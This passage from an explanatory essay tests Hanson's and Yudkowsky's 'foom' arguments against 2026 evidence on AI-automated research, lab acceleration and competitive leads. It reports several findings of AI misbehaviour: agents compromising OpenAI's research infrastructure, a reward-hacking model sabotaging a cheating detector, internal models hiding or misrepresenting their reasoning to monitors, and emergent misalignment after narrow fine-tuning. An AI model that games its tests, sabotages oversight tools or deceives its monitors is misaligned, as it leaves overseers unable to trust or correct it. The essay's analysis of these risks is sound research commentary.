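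| Cyc | A dead end, against Hanson | Yudkowsky |
| AI before brain emulations | Not scored | Yudkowsky, by a small margin |
| Sharing learned content between AIs | Not scored | Hanson |
| Sharing improvements between AIs | Not scored | Hanson |
| Weight of computing power | Hanson closer | Hanson |
| Importance of human content | Hanson closer | Hard to call |
| Number of insights needed | Yudkowsky's case for a few was weak | Hard to call |
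| Overall | Yudkowsky's record mixed at best | Hanson probably a little better |

Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc. Its builders recorded facts as links between symbols, such as "Bob", "works as" and "engineer", and a program drew conclusions from them. Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import this knowledge if knowing a lot was as important as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English names with random strings to see what the system could still do. He thought Cyc would retain a little mathematics and nothing about the real world. By 2023 Cyc had about 25 million hand-built statements, according to its company, and it still had customers, who could check how it reached its conclusions. But language models had far surpassed it without using any of its knowledge.

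Whether Hanson was right about sharing is more debatable. AI designs did converge, as he had predicted, and an improvement to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can also help with speech and images. Sharing what a model has learned is harder. One commenter described a test in which one model learns fact X, another learns fact Y, and someone tries to give either model both facts without retraining. Others replied that engineers can average the parameters of models that began from the same starting point, or train one model on another's answers. Training on a leader's answers may be enough for the purposes of the takeoff debate, because it lets rivals catch up even if their systems store knowledge differently from the leader's.

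Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. According to 1a3orn, the computing power used in training then doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. A commenter objected that modern research papers would have helped the researchers of 2008 more than modern chips. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a trained language model, so the computing power is mainly needed to find the right parameters. The second point partly supports Yudkowsky's guess, which was about running a mind, but it does little to support the idea that a team in a basement could build one, because the team would first have to find the parameters.

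The last two questions were hard to judge because the answers depend on which systems and meanings a reader chooses. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, while language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. One commenter would have given that question to Hanson. On the question about insights, 1a3orn cited a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a great many small ways. A commenter answered that the main idea of the transformer was very simple and that most of the difference came from more computing power. "A few insights" could mean few discoveries, a simple design or a single trick that doubles a system's ability, and these need not go together.

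Relying on people's memories of the debate also makes the predictions harder to score. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", as a hint that general ability carries over between domains. 1a3orn searched the collected debate for the remark and didn't find it. In the debate, Yudkowsky predicted that human-level AI would be able to do many different jobs, but he didn't clearly predict that its architecture would be simple.

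In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first gave less than 4%, then settled on 8% after looking at Olympiad problems and medal thresholds. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had. Nobody can make the same comparison for "about ten" deep insights, because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky specified what would count as one.

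## Do the signs Hanson relied on still hold in December 2026?

Of the signs Hanson relied on, the observation that AI systems did almost nothing to improve themselves is the least true today. By late 2026, AI agents were writing most of the code at Anthropic, running experiments there and at OpenAI, and sometimes suggesting what to try next. But people still set the goals, and no system has rewritten itself within days.

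### How much AI research does AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. Success also varies by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

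*Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI post with the same main title, shows that the agents still relied on people. In the six months before it was published on 6 September, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates how much of its research and development its model Claude carries out. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into categories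 and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each one. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none.

The jump to 26% may exaggerate the change, because a task counts only if Claude leads it rather than collaborates on it. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have been enough for all of them to count. Claude also rates its own role, which could bias the figure even though a separate copy assigns the final grades.

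In March 2023 Hanson said that a system would have to be very good at designing and testing alternative architectures even to attempt a foom. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has evidence on both abilities. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

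These results come close to meeting the testing half of Hanson's condition. Whether they meet the design half is less clear, because people chose the safety problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic also deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models for a better one. Its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time, but this selection favored the models.

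### Has this made progress faster?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

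METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A summary by Globaia adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and that the gains came mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

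A doubling of overall progress would be a bigger effect than it sounds, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If each originally supplied half of the growth and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. But better methods also depend on two things, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally:

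rate of improvement in methods = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the rate with the same computing power then requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for somewhat smaller gains in methods, which gives a range of four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess of about five times. Both estimates depend heavily on how well labour can substitute for computing power, which nobody has measured well.

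The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people read far too much into Anthropic's 26%. He argues that automating tasks is a long way from automating a whole process, which is itself a long way from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. He points to software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and the benefits to users remain unclear. He expects the same in research, with people still doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks.

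Narayanan is right that the 26% doesn't measure progress. METR's estimate comes closer because it measures how good the resulting models are. It is some evidence against the view that human bottlenecks have already absorbed the gains, but it covers only well-specified tasks, which leaves out much of the work Narayanan has in mind.

Even if METR is right, this is very different from foom as Hanson defined it. An agent at OpenAI or Anthropic edits code and launches experiments, but its parameters stay the same while it works. Its discoveries improve AI when a company uses them to train another model. Many copies of several models take part, and people decide which results to use.

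People can also interrupt the process. In July 2026, after agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. But interrupting work on one model may not slow a lab much. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, about 85% of the freed computing power went to training other models.

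### Are a model's values separate from the rest of it?

Hanson's remark that the systems' values were simple and very separate looks weaker after research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The model later gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and even suggested that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

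If a model's values were in a separate module, training it to write bad code should have left them unchanged. But the model seems to have also learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code. Its values may still be compact enough for engineers to find and adjust. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified internal patterns of activity that controlled much of the change, and reversed it with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

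None of this shows value drift through self-modification, because researchers chose the training data and the models did not alter themselves. A later experiment came closer to the conditions of automated research. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

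A model like that could pass its faults on to its successors if it helped train them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation has a 5% chance of an unnoticed, harmful change in values. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such change is about 40%. If better tests catch nine out of ten of these changes, the chance falls to about 5%. Faster progress matters here mainly because it leaves less time for testing, and the calculation is the same whether one lab is ahead or ten are tied.

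Testing may also be getting harder. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. This weakens Hanson's argument that owners who test their systems well would notice a problem.

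### How much is a lead worth?

Hanson also noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. This still seemed broadly true of public models in late 2025, when the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best models overall.

Public models no longer give a full picture of the competition between AI companies. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released. An unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. These companies are far ahead of everyone else, but because at least two companies have such models, the gap isn't evidence that either is far ahead of the other.

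The present rate of progress gives a rough idea of how far ahead a three-month lead puts a developer. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and its Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours. At that rate, a rival three months behind could manage tasks of about seven hours, so the leader could handle tasks 1.7 times as long. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have been 1.3 times as long. The table shows what could happen to a three-month lead over the following year.

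| What happens | Leader's advantage after a year | Time rivals need to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps doubling every four months | 1.7 times | 3 months |
| The leader starts doubling every two months, and rivals do the same three months later | 2.8 times | 3 months |
| The leader starts doubling every two months, and rivals never speed up | 13.5 times | 15 months |

Suppose the leader has a fifth of the world's computing power for AI, and treat task length as a measure of how much a system gets done with that power. To outproduce all its rivals together, the leader then needs systems that can handle tasks more than four times as long as theirs can. It would reach that point after about five months in the last case, but not within the year in either of the others. The leader progresses equally fast in the last two cases, so the outcome depends on whether its rivals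 speed up as well. Even the last case is slower than foom in Hanson's sense. Task length is also a generous measure, because a system that can handle a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as productive.

So far there is more evidence that rivals speed up together. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported large increases in automated research during 2026, although their measures aren't comparable. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up across the field before agents did much research. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

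Secrecy could change this. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks it has something worth copying. Employees at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did this, rivals could no longer train their systems on the leader's answers, and a lab's best research agents would help only that lab. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be consistent with one jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. A local takeoff could therefore begin with little public sign.

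### Jobs and the distance to AAGI

Hanson saw AI as far from taking over a substantial fraction of people's tasks. In February 2026, Coast FM reported that British and American employment statistics showed little sign of any effect from AI, and that job adverts for software engineers were rising (*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*). But national totals can hide losses in particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI were losing ground to their peers in other jobs. One expert in the Coast FM report also warned that the statistics arrive months late.

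Hanson's observation about jobs holds up better than his others if "displacement" means people out of work, but less well if it means tasks taken over by AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and the company's engineers had mostly moved to directing and reviewing. In October, OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Labour statistics would miss this change because these people still have their jobs.

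AAGI also looks much closer than it did to Hanson in 2022. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks of about four minutes, and two years later its successor could complete tasks of 12 hours. A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis has surpassed nearly everyone in one demanding field. Progress in breadth is less certain, because researchers at OpenAI still complain about their agents' judgment.

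Recent forecasts differ mostly on what happens once AI does nearly all the research tasks. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Narayanan expects no sudden break even if AI automates every task in most cognitive jobs.

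A simple series shows why they can look at the same trend and disagree so much. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years of progress, measured at the old rate, each year, and its pace doubles with every further two years' worth. The next two years' worth takes one year, the following two take six months, then three months, and the whole infinite series adds up to two years. If each discovery instead makes the next one harder by just enough to cancel the gain, the pace stays at double the old rate. The series can't continue forever, since training runs take time and factories have to make the chips, but it could go a long way before those limits stopped it.

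Anthropic acknowledges that the trend may stall if more data and computing power don't produce good research judgment, or if chips and electricity run short, but it considers this unlikely. METR reported no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which sceptics would most need to see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

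Forecasters who follow AI closely have recently underestimated how fast it would progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But his is a single missed forecast about speed, measured at one company, and it gives little guidance on whether that company's rivals will keep up.
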